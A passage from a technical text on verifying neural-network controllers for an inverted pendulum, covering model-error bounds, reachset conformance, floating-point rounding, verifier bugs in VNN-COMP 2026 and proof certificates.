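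For the worked controller, consider V ≤ 0.01, which reaches 5.4° from upright. The earlier formula for V' and interval bounds on its coefficients give a = 0.70 on this set. A torque error e changes the acceleration by 3e, and only the part of the gradient in the velocity direction matters, so

V' ≤ −0.70r² + 0.65|e|r.

If |e| is at most 0.05, which is 2.5% of the torque limit, V decreases whenever r is greater than about 0.047. The largest V within this distance is about 0.0026, well below 0.01, so the lean eventually stays below about 2.8°. This bound is conservative, because a constant error of 0.05 moves the rest point by only about 0.95°.

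An error budget of 0.05 would cover the dry friction in the earlier example or a constant angle error of about 0.36°, but not both. The argument also works only if the starting region is small enough, because a larger certified region can tolerate less model error. On V ≤ 0.04, for example, the guaranteed margin a is only about 0.039, so the same calculation fails for a torque error of 0.05.

Errors that disappear when the rod is upright are less harmful. For example, losing a small percentage of the torque reduces the margin but doesn't move the upright rest point, so the rod still converges to it.

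In discrete time, model error acts like the small tolerance in the balancing proofs. If V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step in the model, and model error adds at most ε per step, V eventually falls to about ε/κ or less. The verifier has to prove that V shrinks in the model, but the bound ε has to come from knowledge of the real machine.

### Models fitted to measurements

Some benchmarks replace the plant's equations with a model learned from data or simulation. In one stability benchmark from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, the plant is a small ReLU network trained to approximate a planar quadrotor (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This removes the sines and cosines from the plant model, so tools that handle only ReLU networks can take part.

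Each of the 80 problems in the benchmark concerns a ring of states between two levels of a Lyapunov function. The competition report gives no bound on the difference between the learned model and the quadrotor's equations, so a correct answer proves a property of the learned model only. Extending the result to the equations would require such a bound over the whole region, and extending it to a drone would also require a bound on the difference between the equations and the drone.

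Reachset conformance addresses this gap with measurements. A model is reachset-conformant to a set of recordings if every recorded state or sensor reading is among those the model allows for the same starting state and inputs. When a recording falls outside what the model allows, the engineer enlarges the model's uncertainty until the recording fits.

In the simplest case, we can measure the full state accurately at every step. For each measured state x, we subtract the model's prediction g(x) from the next measured state. Let W be the smallest box that contains zero and all these differences. The enlarged model then allows any next state in g(x) + W, and a verifier has to prove its claim for every choice within W. If the sensors are inexact, the model also needs a set of possible measurement errors.

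W can become so large that no proof succeeds. For the controller in the worked example, the proof on the region V ≤ 0.01 fails once the torque error can exceed about 0.1. More measurements either enlarge W or leave it unchanged, so extra data can invalidate a proof that held with fewer measurements.

No finite number of measurements can confirm that the enlarged model covers every future run, although a single measurement outside it would show that the model is wrong. The recordings may miss some starting states, and the motor may wear out after they are made.

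Even if the machine doesn't change, we can only bound the chance that its next run leaves the box W. Suppose we record N comparable runs of the pendulum. The next run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 runs, so the chance that it sets a new record in a given direction is at most 1/(N + 1). W has four sides, two for each state variable, so the chance of leaving it is at most 4/(N + 1).

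For 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.4%, which at 100 runs a day would allow one violation roughly every two and a half days. For Sigi, with four state variables and five runs per task, the bound is 8/6, which guarantees nothing because it is greater than 1.

### Rounding in the controller

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts before adding 1.

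Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a bound that is correct for a network in real-number arithmetic need not contain the outputs of the deployed network. Interval arithmetic contains those outputs if it uses the same precision and order of operations, but parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues also built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks.

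Ordinary rounding is usually far less dangerous. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested an image-classifier certifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. Each certificate is a guarantee that the classifier predicts the same class for every image within a given distance of the original. Rounding in the networks made some certificates false, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. For three normally trained networks at their standard distances, a search found no false certificates for test images.

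Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one of the networks and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect on the outputs, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them.

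For a continuous controller, a small rounding error has the same effect as any other small torque error. In single precision, the torque from the controller in the worked example has an error of roughly 10⁻⁷, which moves the rod's rest point by about two millionths of a degree. If an adversary made the error a million times larger, as in Murray's modified network, the torque could be wrong by about 0.1 and the rod would lean by about 1.9°.

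Murray also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding, both in the network and in its own calculations. It requires activation functions that the computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't cover the controller in the worked example, which uses tanh.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the machine. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that idealised network models leave out the number formats and numerical optimisations used in the final system. Tools that analyse program code can include these details, but in earlier studies they scaled poorly to large networks and in some settings often gave incorrect results. Controllers for the pendulum can be very small, so scale may be less of a problem.

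### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is also a program and may contain bugs. VNN-COMP 2026 recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of its 13 tools. Agate had 955 such cases, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one and solved 3,164 problems.

A low count of incorrect results doesn't prove that a tool is sound. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one. SobolBox, for example, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its positive answers are unsound. It gave 204 such answers, but the competition recorded only two incorrect results for it.

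Two of the competition's benchmarks test soundness more directly. One turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into verification problems, half of which have a counterexample. The other contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches have difficulty finding. Rounding complicates these checks, because a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid in one program but not in another. The organisers therefore run every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

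It is safer to have the verifier produce a certificate that a much smaller program checks. For a branch-and-bound proof, the certificate could list the final boxes and the linear bounds on each. The checker would confirm that the boxes cover the region and that every bound is correct, so the proof wouldn't rely on the graphics processor or the method that chose the boxes. For a periodic orbit, the certificate could consist of the approximate states, the matrix A and the radius r*, which the checker could use to recompute Y, Z₀ and Z₂.

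Proof assistants such as Rocq can make the checker more trustworthy, because they accept a theorem only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. Murray formalised his rounding theory in Rocq, assuming a few standard properties of matrix norms without proof. But the certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate Python program with no formal proof, so a programming error could still make its answers wrong. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for positive answers.

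A proof assistant can check what follows from a gravity coefficient of 15, but not whether 15 is the right value for a particular rod.

### What a proof about a wrong model is worth

A proof about an inaccurate model can still be useful because it can expose design faults. The earlier network that gave an output of 0.37 at its intended rest point would have been wrong on almost any version of its plant. The second rest point of a continuous pendulum controller follows from continuity and the weak motor, so small errors in mass or friction don't remove it. Engineers can also test a counterexample by placing the rod at the reported state and releasing it, which takes much less work than validating the whole model.

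Some faults exist only in the model, such as a cart reaching enormous speeds on an endless track. Testing can usually expose these false alarms. A successful proof is harder to interpret, because the real machine may still have a fault caused by something the model leaves out, such as the sensor offset on Sigi.

Improving a controller until a proof succeeds can make the machine less reliable. For example, doubling the worked controller's input weights moves its neighbouring rest points out to about 23.5°, which looks like an improvement in a model without delay, but it also reduces the longest tolerable delay from 0.18 to 0.11 seconds and the longest hold from 0.40 to 0.17 seconds. On a machine with a total delay of 0.15 seconds, the original controller can balance the rod but the modified one can't.
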